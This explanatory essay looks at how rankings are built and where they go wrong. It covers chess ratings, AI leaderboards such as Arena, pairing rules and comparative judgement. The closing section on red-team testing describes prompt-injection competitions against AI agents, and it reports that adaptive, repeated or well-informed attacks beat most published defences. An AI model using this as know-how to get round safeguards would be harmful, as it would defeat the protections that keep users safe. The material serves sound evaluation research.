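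Meeting the condition doesn't make the ratings accurate. B and Y meet it after four games, with a margin of 390 points.

Software can also return ratings that the results don't determine. Fang and colleagues note that penalizing extreme ratings, or adding a prior assumption about them, produces a finite answer whatever the results. If the penalty is on the squares of the ratings and no games link the two groups, the fit will give both groups the same average. These equal averages come entirely from the penalty, but the ratings look like any others in the table. Evaluators who use such a penalty should therefore check separately that games link the groups.

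### Closed pools in chess

Claude Bloodgood, an American serving a life sentence for murder, organised chess tournaments in a Virginia prison. According to Grinberg's *Killer Bloodgood*, the United States Chess Federation (USCF) rated Bloodgood at 1873 in 1978 and 2386 in 1993, although its records showed no games in between. Over about five years from 1994, Bloodgood played 3,174 rated games in 699 prison tournaments. The rating reached 2712 on the 1996 annual list, high enough to qualify for the US championship. The Chessgames.com page *Claude Frizzel Bloodgood* lists a rating of 2702 for that year, the second highest in the country, and wins in over 91% of the games.

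A 91% score corresponds to a lead of about 400 rating points. The results inside the prison would look the same whether Bloodgood's true strength was 2700 and his opponents averaged 2300, or his true strength was 1700 and they averaged 1300. Some of the tournaments admitted outsiders, and Virginia players who met Bloodgood there told Grinberg that 1700 was about right.

Those few outside games couldn't correct the rating quickly. With a K-factor of 16, a loss lowers a rating by at most 16 points, so removing 1,000 points would take more than 60 straight losses. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the same games would have lowered the whole prison pool's ratings at once, though with a wide margin of error.

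Plain Elo only moves points from losers to winners, so the average rating in a closed pool can't rise. The extra points must come from elsewhere, such as newcomers' first ratings. Critics alleged that established inmates deliberately lost to new ones, who got high first ratings and then lost to Bloodgood. Bloodgood denied wrongdoing and blamed the federation's system. If the critics were right, even the 400-point lead inside the prison is unreliable.

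The federation dealt with the problem by treating prison ratings as not comparable to others. The agenda for its August meeting (USCF, 1996) included a motion to keep prison members off the Top 50 lists and another to treat a prison rating as based on a single game once its holder became a regular member, so that a few games outside would outweigh it. According to the USCF summary of the meeting, delegates barred prison ratings from both the Top 50 lists and invitations, which protected the championship but did not correct the ratings.

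The federation's Ratings Committee announced a wider revision in 1997, mainly so that ratings would keep up with fast-improving schoolchildren. It gave bonus points for unusually strong results, but only to players who faced no opponent more than once in the event. This condition stops a player from collecting bonuses from a single cooperative opponent, but a group of inmates could still take turns playing one another.

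Ratings in different pools can also diverge when no one suspects cheating, because each federation adjusts its own scale. *Ratings Committee Report* (Glickman, 2024) describes how US ratings fell from the mid-1990s to 2000, then began to recover under a new system in 2001. FIDE changed its own scale in March 2024 by raising each rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000, so a player rated 1500 went up to 1700.

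The US federation uses a formula to convert FIDE ratings into its own, both for newcomers and for members who play in FIDE events that it doesn't rate. It changed the formula on the day of FIDE's increase. For FIDE ratings up to 2000, the new version was

US rating = 932 + 0.564 × FIDE rating

FIDE had compressed every 100 points below 2000 into 60, so the formula should have expanded them again. Instead it gave 0.564 US points for each FIDE point below 2000, compared with 1.02 above, as if the committee had applied the compression a second time. The player who went from 1500 to 1700 would have received a US rating of 1891. In the next *Ratings Committee Report*, Glickman (2025) acknowledged the error. The correction lowered the converted ratings by about 200 points and applied retroactively from 1 March 2024.

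### How many models Arena has retired

AI models drop out of competition much faster than chess players. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that by spring 2025 Arena had almost stopped using 205 of its 243 public models in battles, although its public code listed only 47 as retired. These 205 included 80% of the proprietary models, 88% of those with downloadable weights and 89% of the fully open-source ones.

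Arena's rule at the time allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three providers offered something better at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues objected that outsiders couldn't check this, because prices vary between hosts and "and/or" leaves it unclear whether one condition is enough. They proposed retiring the bottom 30% of each licence group instead. That would be easier to audit and more even-handed, but the retired models' votes would still go out of date.

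They also warned that so many removals could disconnect the comparison graph. This is unlikely, because retiring a model doesn't delete its past games. In August 2025, Arena added battles with retired models to its published vote counts and explained that its ratings already used them. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026), a design for ranking AI agents that operate computers, also keeps removed agents' battles. Each new model meets current models, which met earlier ones. This chain would break only if a platform replaced nearly all its models at once.

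Long chains are less precise, however. A direct link of 3,000 votes between two equal models has a margin of error of about 12 points, while a chain of ten such links has a margin of about 39. Arena has many parallel chains, so its margins should be smaller.

### Two simulations of retirement

In the first simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, four models play 2,000 battles, mostly on one task in the first half and mostly on another in the second. In one version all four play throughout, and in the other, model D retires halfway. Model B beats D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. If both tasks were equally common, B would win 55% of their games, a lead of 35 rating points. On the first task alone, its lead would be 382 points. When D retires halfway, B's record against D comes mostly from the first task, where B does better.

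Retiring D moved B and C up in the ranking and A and D down. Singh and colleagues call the ranking without retirement the true one, but that is correct only if the target is average performance over the whole period. If the target is performance on current prompts, keeping D in the draw doesn't fully solve the problem, because half the votes still come from the earlier period.

The second simulation used a sparser comparison graph. Seven models with true ratings from 1000 to 1450 again played 2,000 battles. When every pair could meet, the fitted ranking matched the true one. When each model could meet only some of the others, the fitted ranking misplaced the bottom four. Three of those four were only about 50 points apart, so small errors could reorder them.

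The paper describes this second graph as both "sparse" and "disconnected". More votes on the same pairs would eventually fix a sparse but connected graph, but not a disconnected one. The paper shows only one set of results for each graph, so it doesn't establish how often such a sparse graph would produce the wrong order.

Both results come from simulations with invented strengths, and the reversal between B and D is extreme. They show that retirement can distort a ranking, but not that it has distorted Arena's. Singh and colleagues had no access to Arena's complete raw data and say only that its graph could become disconnected.

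### Changing conditions on the real leaderboard

There is better evidence that Arena's test conditions have changed. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and it began counting the resulting votes in May. According to Arena's changelog, these battles involve longer and harder prompts, with more coding and more detailed instructions. Models retired before March have no such votes. Arena expected scores to "shift slightly" as it added the earlier votes, but it gave no figure for the effect on comparisons with retired models.

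The new votes also contain no ties, which can stretch the rating scale. If a model wins 60% of the votes that have a winner, and 30% of ordinary votes are ties, its lead will be 49 points in ordinary battles but 70 in the new ones. Arena also corrected the new votes for voters' bias toward the reply on the left and toward models from the same company as the one they had already been chatting with.

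The voters can change too. On Arena's video leaderboards, members of a Discord community used to vote on one another's prompts. Since the move to Arena's own site, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote.

Arena's reweighting can make a retired model's votes count for more, but it doesn't solve this problem because those votes still come from old prompts and old voters. The changelog doesn't report how well connected the comparison graph is or how far retired models' ratings have drifted. Arena could measure connectivity from its existing records, but measuring drift would require new votes on old models.

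### Anchors, retests and dates

Chess has no fixed point for measuring drift, because every player improves or declines. The US Ratings Committee instead uses a reference group of active players aged 35 to 45, and tries to keep their ratings near the level of late 1997. In 2023 it made bonus points easier to earn, but the group's average still fell slightly the following year. Glickman (2026) found in the latest *Ratings Committee Report* that ratings had recovered modestly but were still below the target.

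A frozen model doesn't learn or age, so it can serve as an anchor, a model kept permanently in the pool of opponents so that others can be compared with it. Models with downloadable weights are the safest choice because an evaluator can keep running them after the developer stops supporting them. A hosted model works as an anchor only while its provider keeps it available and unchanged. The same weights may also behave differently on different services, and Arena has listed versions of one image model separately because their hosting differed. An evaluator should therefore freeze the software and settings as well.

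An evaluator needs at least two anchors to detect drift. If results depend only on differences in strength, a change in a single anchor's results could come from changes in its opponents. With two anchors, the evaluator can track the gap between them. If one led the other by 50 points last year and leads by 10 this year, the prompts or voters must have changed, because the models haven't. About 1,160 head-to-head votes each year would give each year's gap a margin of error of 20 points, and the change in the gap a margin of about 28. Anchors with different strengths, such as one better at coding and one better at writing, would help show what kind of change occurred.

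Retests apply the same idea to retired models. LMSYS brought back the March version of GPT-4 for one in 2023. It collected about 1,000 votes, which give a margin of roughly 20 points, small enough to detect a large change over one summer but not a small one. Retesting 20 old models with 1,160 votes each would take 23,200 votes, about 0.25% of the total on Arena's November 2026 text leaderboard. The main drawbacks are the expense of hosting the models and showing visitors worse replies than they could get elsewhere.

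Link games between old and new models are worth adding wherever two groups have played each other only a few times. These games strengthen the weak connection between the groups in the comparison graph, but evaluators can use them to detect drift only if they compare the new results with earlier ones.

A leaderboard can easily show when each model last received votes. It can also widen a model's margin of error the longer the model goes without them. Glicko, a rating system that Glickman developed for chess, does this because a player's skill may have changed during an absence. A frozen model doesn't change, but the wider margin would allow for changes in the test. A platform could also fit ratings only to recent votes, but retired models would disappear from the ranking, and fewer comparisons would link the remaining models.

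For a large leaderboard, the best choice is a small set of anchors with downloadable weights, plus a date on every retired model's score. Retests can wait until someone needs a precise comparison between old and new models. The anchors will eventually need replacing, because an old model's games provide little information once it loses almost every vote. Each new anchor should start while the old one is still competitive, so that the two can play enough games to link scores from their periods.

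## Rules for choosing which pairs to compare

Anchors and retests leave a platform with fewer votes for comparing its current models. A pairing rule divides all the votes among these purposes, which affects how many votes a ranking needs, how precise it is and sometimes whether it is biased.

The most thorough rule is all-play-all, in which every competitor meets every other equally often. Everyone then has the same schedule, so even plain win rates are comparable. The drawback is the number of comparisons needed, because n competitors make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A 20-point margin of error takes 1,160 votes per pair, so achieving it for every pair on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard would take about 105 million votes, more than 11 times the number Arena has.

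However, a ranking doesn't need a precise result for every pair. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (Haak and Schaer, 2025) simulated rating 1,000 texts by how slanted their language is. Comparing every pair once would take 499,500 comparisons, but 24 rounds, or 12,000 comparisons, gave a ranking that correlated 0.92 with the true order. Pairing texts with similar scores beat random pairing in every version of the simulation.

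Uniform random pairing gives every pair the same chance of meeting. It needs no ratings, and over many votes the number of meetings per pair evens out. But it collects few votes on the comparisons that most readers care about. With 427 models, the top two would meet about once in 91,000 battles. Settling the seven-point gap between the two leading Gemini models by direct votes alone would take about 9,500 meetings. Random pairing also uses many votes on pairs whose result is easy to predict.

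### How much one comparison is worth

If the favourite wins with probability p, the information that one comparison gives about the gap between two models is proportional to

p(1 − p)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information one match gives about the rating gap between two players is p(1 − p), where p is the favourite's chance of winning. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%, so one even match gives as much information as about 5.3 matches with a 95% favourite. A win for a 95% favourite is expected and barely changes the ratings. An upset changes them a lot, but upsets are too rare to make up the difference.

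| Favourite's lead in Elo points | Favourite's expected score | p(1 − p) | Games worth 100 even ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.230 | 109 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.183 | 137 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.083 | 303 |
| 511 | 95% | 0.048 | 526 |

Evaluators get most of the benefit of close matching by avoiding pairs whose ratings differ by 400 points or more, and they gain little from matching models more closely than about 100 points.

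Matching models very closely can make a leaderboard's estimates of the gaps between distant models less precise. A platform can compare a strong model with a weak one directly, or split the same number of games between two closer matchups, each against a third model rated halfway between them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the indirect comparison is more precise only if the full gap is more than about 580 points. Below that, the extra step adds more error than the closer matches remove.

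### Swiss pairing and lucky records

Swiss pairing, a format common in chess tournaments, pairs competitors at random in the first round and then matches those with the same or nearly the same number of wins. It needs only a running score. Pairing by rating is more exact but requires refitting the ratings as results come in.

Both rules choose opponents using earlier results, which are partly luck when the record is short. If essays of exactly equal quality are each compared 20 times, some will finish with 13 wins and 7 losses by chance, equally often under random and Swiss pairing. That record puts an essay 108 Elo points above its opponents. Under random pairing, the opponents are a mixed group, so the essay is rated about 108 points above average. Under Swiss pairing, most of its opponents have been lucky too. If their ratings are 80 points too high on average, the essay is rated 188 points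 above average. Unlucky essays are likewise rated too low, so the ratings spread out even though the essays are equally good.

Some schools use comparative judgement, in which assessors choose the better of two pieces of work and a Bradley-Terry fit turns their choices into a scale. Alastair Pollitt, formerly of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, proposed an adaptive version that begins with four Swiss rounds and then keeps pairing work of similar quality. Its supporters reported very high reliability from fewer comparisons. The usual measure, scale separation reliability, estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality.

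Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data, when the correct value is zero. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, then found inflation with real English essays. Their adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97, but comparing every possible pair among some of the essays gave 0.82. About 18% of the variation was therefore error, not the 3% implied by the adaptive figure. A non-adaptive study had a reliability of only 0.70, yet its scores agreed slightly better with the examiner's marks, so the 0.97 was no evidence that adaptive pairing had produced better scores.

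Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, looked for a way to remove the bias while keeping adaptive pairing. They simulated 1,000 assessments for each of six combinations of pairing rule and spread of quality. Each assessment had 100 pieces of work with 20 comparisons each, the number that No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, normally asks of schools. Analysts usually add a small penalty to the fit to limit extreme estimates. All four penalties that Hamilton and Tawn tested greatly reduced the bias under random pairing, but only one did under Swiss pairing.

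The formulas suggest why. The most common penalty adjusts a piece's number of wins by

ε × (1 − 2 × wins / comparisons)

where ε is a small constant, 0.3 by default in the software. The adjustment is zero for a piece that wins half its comparisons. Swiss pairing pulls even the best work towards a 50% record, so the penalty fades for the pieces that need it most. The penalty that worked uses a piece's estimated chance of beating the rest of the set, which stays high for strong work whatever its schedule.

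Digital Assess, a platform that uses Pollitt's method, made its pairing less adaptive in response to the criticism. No More Marking stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes Bramley's dispute with the software team and the changes the team made to the algorithm.

Large leaderboards for language models are much less exposed to this problem. The models ranked by Chiang and colleagues averaged about 8,000 votes each, which gives a standard error of about 4 points, compared with 78 for an essay with 20 comparisons. Random error that small has little effect on which models are paired. In the simulation by Sargent and colleagues, which had about 2,000 votes per model, adaptive pairing also did no visible harm to the weighted margins of error.

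Small benchmarks are more exposed to opponent selection bias than schools are. After ten matches, a model's rating has a standard error of about 110 points, so the organiser shouldn't use the benchmark's own early results to choose opponents. Ratings from another leaderboard are safer, because a model that was lucky there is no more likely to be lucky in the new matches.

### Arena's rule of 2024

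In its first months Arena concentrated votes on models with similar performance. Chiang and colleagues then developed an active sampling rule, which gives more votes to pairs where one more vote would narrow the margin of error most:

chance of drawing a pair ∝ √(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has, and V is the estimated variance of the weighted votes behind its win rate. The two terms represent the uncertainty before and after one more vote. If two pairs have the same V, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with 400. The rule therefore tends to even out the number of votes per pair.

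Chiang and colleagues tested the rule on simulated votes, using ratings fitted to 213,576 real votes. Estimating the pairs' win rates to a set precision took 6,800 votes with random pairing and 4,400 with active sampling. Estimating the ratings took 17,200 and 16,400, a reduction of less than 5%. Active sampling is therefore well worth using for a table of head-to-head results, but it makes little difference to a leaderboard that publishes only ratings.

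A platform can instead focus its comparisons on one uncertain model. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) calculated which extra comparisons would narrow a chosen model's margin most in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. On average, 12 such comparisons narrowed the margin more than 12 chosen by an Arena-style rule, though both reductions were under 1%. Random pairs barely narrowed it, but they were a weak baseline because they seldom included the chosen model.

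### Arena's current policy and the dispute over exposure

Arena now deliberately shows some models more often than others. Under its April 2026 policy, models usually have an equal chance of selection, with adjustments including more battles for new and leading models. The policy includes no figures for how many more battles these models get. In a post marking its second anniversary, LMArena said the aims were to keep the best models in front of visitors and to settle new models' ratings quickly. The policy also guarantees that at least 20% of battles will be between two public models, which leaves up to 80% for battles that include an unreleased one.

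*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated these differences for January to March 2025. Singh and colleagues defined a model's sampling rate as the share of a day's battles in which it appeared, and compared providers by the highest rate any of their models reached on any day. This maximum was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a smaller AI company. If the roughly 40 public models in regular use had appeared equally often, each would have been in about 5% of battles.

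A model's maximum daily share of battles is higher than its typical share because random variation raises the share on some days. In a sample of about 150 battles a day, 34% is 51 appearances and 3.3% is five. Over 40 days, a model with a constant rate of 26% would typically reach about 34% on its highest day, and a model with a constant rate of 1% would reach about 3%. The tenfold difference between the maximums is therefore a poor estimate of the usual difference, which could have been larger or smaller.

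The totals are less affected by this kind of luck, but they are also uneven. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. They argued that Arena had departed both from its own active sampling rule and from the consistent sampling rates promised in a December 2024 policy. They urged it to return to active sampling, which does not depend on who made a model.

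Arena didn't dispute the rates. It replied that it shows the best models more often "regardless of provider" to improve the user experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of the best models. That is a reasonable way to run a site that depends on unpaid visitors, but the reply doesn't address the objection that a smaller lab couldn't tell from the published policy how much exposure its model would get.

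Models that appear in fewer comparisons have less precise ratings. A model with 30,000 votes has a margin of error of about 4 points, compared with about 12 for a model with 3,000. Extra votes for the leading models help readers who want to know which model is best, but they leave the other models' ratings less precise.

Uneven sampling affects bias less directly. Where votes don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, an unweighted rating for a mid-ranked model depends too heavily on its results against the top models, because they appear in so many battles. Appearing more often doesn't itself raise a model's rating, since the model collects more losses along with more wins. Arena began reweighting only after Singh and colleagues had collected their battles, so the ratings of early 2025 may have had this bias, but its size can't be determined from the sampling rates alone.

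Reweighting keeps the scores unbiased only if every pair is sometimes compared and, when the choice of models depends on the prompt, the weights do too. The policy's claim that reweighting works "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set" is therefore too strong.

Weighting also cannot cancel the training advantage a lab gains when its model appears in more comparisons. A lab that serves its model through its own API receives every prompt Arena sends to the model. Singh and colleagues found that labs whose models run on another company's service could often request only 20% of the data involving their models. A higher score gained by training on the extra prompts may be accurate, but other labs had less opportunity to gain it.

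### Placement matches and proximity sampling

*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that favors close matches much more strongly. It collects votes inside consumer apps by occasionally showing users replies from two or three models during ordinary conversations. The analysis covers 501,003 comparisons of 49 models. About 98% of the comparisons come from Joyland, an app for chatting with fictional characters.

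A new model starts with *placement matches*, a binary search through the ranking. It plays a set number of battles against the model in the middle, then moves to the middle of the upper half if it wins most of them or the middle of the lower half if it loses most. The search ends when the new model wins about half its battles or when fewer than three candidates remain. With 49 models, this takes about five rounds.

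A short placement round can easily move a new model in the wrong direction in the ranking. Wang and colleagues used ten battles for placement in one test. A newcomer 100 rating points stronger than its opponent would lose most of them about 11% of the time and split them evenly another 16%. Later battles can correct the error, since a model placed too low will keep beating its neighbours.

After placement, *proximity sampling* draws a model's opponents only from those within a set number of rating points of it, favouring pairs with the fewest battles so far. In a simulation with 100 models spread over 1,000 points, the ratings were most accurate with a threshold of around 150 points. A wider threshold wasted battles on lopsided pairs, and a narrower one left distant models linked only by long chains of comparisons.

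Wang and colleagues also calculated the total variance of the ratings. It was 37% lower than with random pairing at 10,000 battles and 32% lower at a million, so random pairing would need about 59% and 46% more battles, respectively, to match it. These savings are far larger than the 5% that Chiang and colleagues found for ratings, partly because randomly paired models in this simulation were often hundreds of rating points apart.

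Proximity sampling had a smaller advantage with real votes. Wang and colleagues replayed 1,093,875 Arena votes on 129 models in the order they arrived, using only votes between models whose ratings were within a set threshold of each other. Narrow thresholds did worse than Arena's own mix of pairs, and proximity sampling caught up only when the threshold was about 250 points. It then reached a typical error of 3.07 points with 66% of the votes, about an eighth fewer than the 75% Arena's mix needed to reach 3.00. Both errors look small partly because the "true" ratings came from the same votes.

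Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results at narrow thresholds to sparse links between models. The Bradley-Terry model's poor fit to real votes may also have contributed, since only the simulated votes followed it exactly. Under a strict threshold, distant pairs have no chance of meeting, so reweighting can't recover the ratings that equal exposure would have produced. The live platform has some distant pairs, mostly because of its early random battles, placement matches and a substitute model used when another fails.

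### What a pairing policy should include

A platform can favour close or important pairs and still keep its ratings correctable if it gives every pair a minimum chance of being compared. The simplest way is to draw a fixed share of battles at random, as Sargent and colleagues did with a tenth of the draws in their simulation. The minimum should cover the models currently in use. Forty models make 780 pairs, so if a tenth of one million battles were drawn at random, each pair would get about 128 votes. Spread over all 427 models, those random battles would give each pair about one vote, and the few votes on rare pairs would need such large weights that the ratings would become erratic.

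For each battle, the platform should also log the probability of selecting that pair at the time. Counting past meetings gives a poor estimate of this probability when a pair has few votes. If selection depends on the prompt, the platform should log the probability for that prompt. This adds only one number per vote, and publishing it would let outsiders recalculate the ratings for whatever mix of opponents matters to them.

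Finally, a platform should publish a pairing policy with specific figures before it collects votes. For example, it could commit to showing the top ten models twice as often as the rest, and a new model three times as often until it has 3,000 votes. Labs could then check whether their models were shown as often as promised, and the platform couldn't change a model's opponents in response to its early results.

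## Red-team success rates and the choice of attacker

The usual score in a red-team test is the *attack success rate*, the share of a red team's attempts that make a model do something it should refuse or avoid. This is the attacker's win rate, so a low figure can come from a robust model or a weak attacker.

The attacker can matter about as much as the defence. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes a spring 2026 competition in which teams wrote attacking and defending programs that all ran on the same language model. Success rates varied by 26.5 percentage points across the defending programs and by 23.3 points across the attacking ones.

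### Three targets for one score

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which studies often leave undefined. They argue that rates can be compared only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate measures its own probability accurately. A study that tries one attack once and another hundreds of times fails the first condition, as would a drug trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

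An evaluator could reasonably aim to measure the average success rate over a stated set of attackers, or the success rate of the strongest attacker within a stated budget of attempts, time or money. A third option is the average over the attackers who will target the model in use, weighted by how many attempts each kind makes. Suppose three attackers succeed against model A in 2%, 5% and 90% of their attempts, and each succeeds against model B in 20%. Suppose also that in use, 90% of attempts come from people like the first attacker, 9% from people like the second and 1% from people like the third.

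| Model | Attackers' success rates | Equal average | Strongest attacker | Expected in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2%, 5%, 90% | 32% | 90% | 3% |
| B | 20%, 20%, 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Model A is much safer than Model B in everyday use but much less safe against an expert attacker. Weighting the attackers equally gives A an average attack success rate of 32%, which isn't close to the rate for any single attacker. If the developer had left the third attacker out of the test, none of A's rates would be above 5%.

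Which success rate matters depends on the harm. For a shopping assistant that sometimes gives away a discount code, the expected rate is enough to estimate the cost. Where one success could be a disaster, the strongest attacker's rate matters most. Even the expected rate is sensitive to rare experts, who make 1% of the attempts on model A but account for 29% of the successes. If they made 5% of the attempts, A's expected rate would double to about 7%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly argues that a service handling a million queries has to allow for the one-in-a-million query, so its risk depends on the extremes rather than the average.

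### How the number of attempts changes the rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A paper could report either figure as the attack success rate, because many studies count the share of harmful goals that an attacker eventually achieves rather than the share of attempts that succeed.

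Chouldechova and colleagues found a study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival, but gave its own method 392 tries at each goal and the rival only one. A method that worked on only 1% of tries would achieve 98% of its goals if it had 392 tries at each. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered harmful requests to one model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests worked at least once. In another study, the best specialised method scored 88% on that model and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but simple repetition is clearly a strong baseline.

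The settings of an attack program raise the same problem. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested one program with three settings. Against one model, the best single setting achieved 69% of the goals, and the three settings combined achieved 88%. Some of that gain came from having three times as many tries.

An average rate per attempt isn't enough to predict what happens over many attempts. If attacks always succeed on one goal in 100 and never on the rest, the average is 1% and stays there however long the attacker continues. Attackers can also learn from their failures. Jain and colleagues had three language models attack one another and themselves in 945 battles of up to 15 rounds. In the first round, attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 1.0% of battles. By round 15, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5%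 and 16.8%, respectively.

That rise doesn't by itself show that the attackers learned, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance of success each would have about a 14% chance of at least one success. In a smaller experiment that provides better evidence, Jain and colleagues found that attackers won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and none of 36 when they couldn't.

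### Defences tested against weak attackers

Developers who test against weak or fixed attackers overstate how robust their models are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program with little computing power. When the attackers adapted to each defence and had far more computing power, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences, for example, let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark but over 95% of the adaptive attacks.

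Attackers also did better when they knew how the defence worked. Against a defence called MELON, an automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% with full knowledge. The researchers also held a contest for human attackers, with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. On a subset of the scenarios, the entrants collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for an automated search. The human figure combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program.

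The original results may have been accurate for the attacks tested, but they were poor evidence of how well the defences would work against an attacker who could respond to them. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, so their success rates are closer to what the strongest attacker would achieve. They warn against using these rates to compare defences.

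If the aim is to estimate the success rate of the strongest possible attacker, a weak panel can only make the estimate too low. Apart from judging errors and luck, the success rate of the best attacker tested so far is a minimum for the true rate, and testing a better attacker can only raise that minimum. A successful attack therefore shows that a defence can be broken, but if every attack fails, a stronger attacker might still succeed.

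A useless defence can get a perfect score against a weak attacker. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform that matches attacking programs with defending ones. In one run of 30 rounds, a deliberately minimal defence had a defence rate of 100% without blocking anything, because the model behind it refused every attack. Shen and colleagues therefore also calculate a rate that counts only the attacks the defence itself stopped. They also check whether each blocked attack would have worked on the model alone, to distinguish easy blocks from difficult ones.

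A failed attack is stronger evidence that a model is safe when the attacker succeeds much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both, its failure is no evidence either way. An attacker who beats almost every model is therefore of little use for ranking them, but may be the right choice for a worst-case test. The strongest fixed opponent in the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues was similarly of little use for ranking.

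Kaur also calculates how many failures an evaluator needs for good evidence that an attacker's success rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, 299 independent attempts would all fail slightly less than 5% of the time. Even after such a run, a more skilled attacker could still have a much higher success rate.

### Easy targets and selected successes

Red teams can also make a model look less robust than it is by choosing easy scenarios or reporting only successful attacks. Suppose attackers succeed 1% of the time in one scenario and 9% in another. If they divide their attempts evenly, the overall success rate is 5%, but if they make nine tenths of their attempts in the easier scenario, it rises to 8.2%. Prizes for each success encourage attackers to favor the easier scenario.

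Some tests include requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a published study. Between 31% and 52% of these had succeeded in that study without any attack method, depending on the model. The requests included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities.

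Judge errors can bias the rate in either direction. In another of their examples, two models each fail half the time, and an automated judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's replies. But the judge tends to miss harmful replies from the first model and to flag harmless ones from the second, so the measured rates are 46% for the first and 60% for the second. Evaluators should therefore check a judge's errors separately for each model.

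### Who attacked which model in two public competitions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition in which people tried to manipulate AI agents through the emails, web pages and files that the agents read. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed the competition, and the security company Gray Swan AI ran it.

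The organisers gave the models random aliases, different for each participant, and listed them alphabetically. The first alias was the default, so participants started on what was effectively a random model. They could then switch models and scenarios whenever they liked. The aliases prevented participants from choosing a model by its reputation, but they could still find one that was easy to break and stay with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000. Participants may have drifted towards easier models, though these two totals are weak evidence that they did.

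Extra attempts can bias the success rate against a model if the people making them are unusually skilled or choose easier scenarios, but they don't raise it by themselves. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence, but argue that the ranking reflects differences between the models. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relationship with the success rate. This comparison doesn't account for how skilled the attackers were. Differences in skill are unlikely to explain the 17-fold gap between the highest and lowest success rates, but they could explain a small gap, such as the one between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%).

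Participants also decided which attempts to submit for judging. About 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions succeeded, four times the rate for all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues calculated their published rates over all attempts, which limits the effect of participants' selection.

Gray Swan had run a larger competition in 2025, with almost 2,000 participants, 22 models under aliases and $171,800 in prizes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. Every model failed at least once on every type of behaviour tested, so by that measure the success rate was 100%. OpenAI's o3 joined after participants had had time to practise on the other models, and the researchers say its late entry may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it.

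The organisers of both competitions built benchmarks from attacks that had already worked. In the 2026 set of 2,679 attacks, the success rate was 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, five times the rate against it in the competition, and 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the weakest model in the competition, but on this set attacks against it succeeded 45% of the time, less often than against Qwen and one of Amazon's models. Sets like these are useful for finding weaknesses, but their success rates greatly overstate how often an ordinary attempt would succeed.

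### Rating attackers and models together

The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, can adjust for differences in attackers' skill. It gives each attacker a skill and each AI model a robustness:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(robustness − skill))

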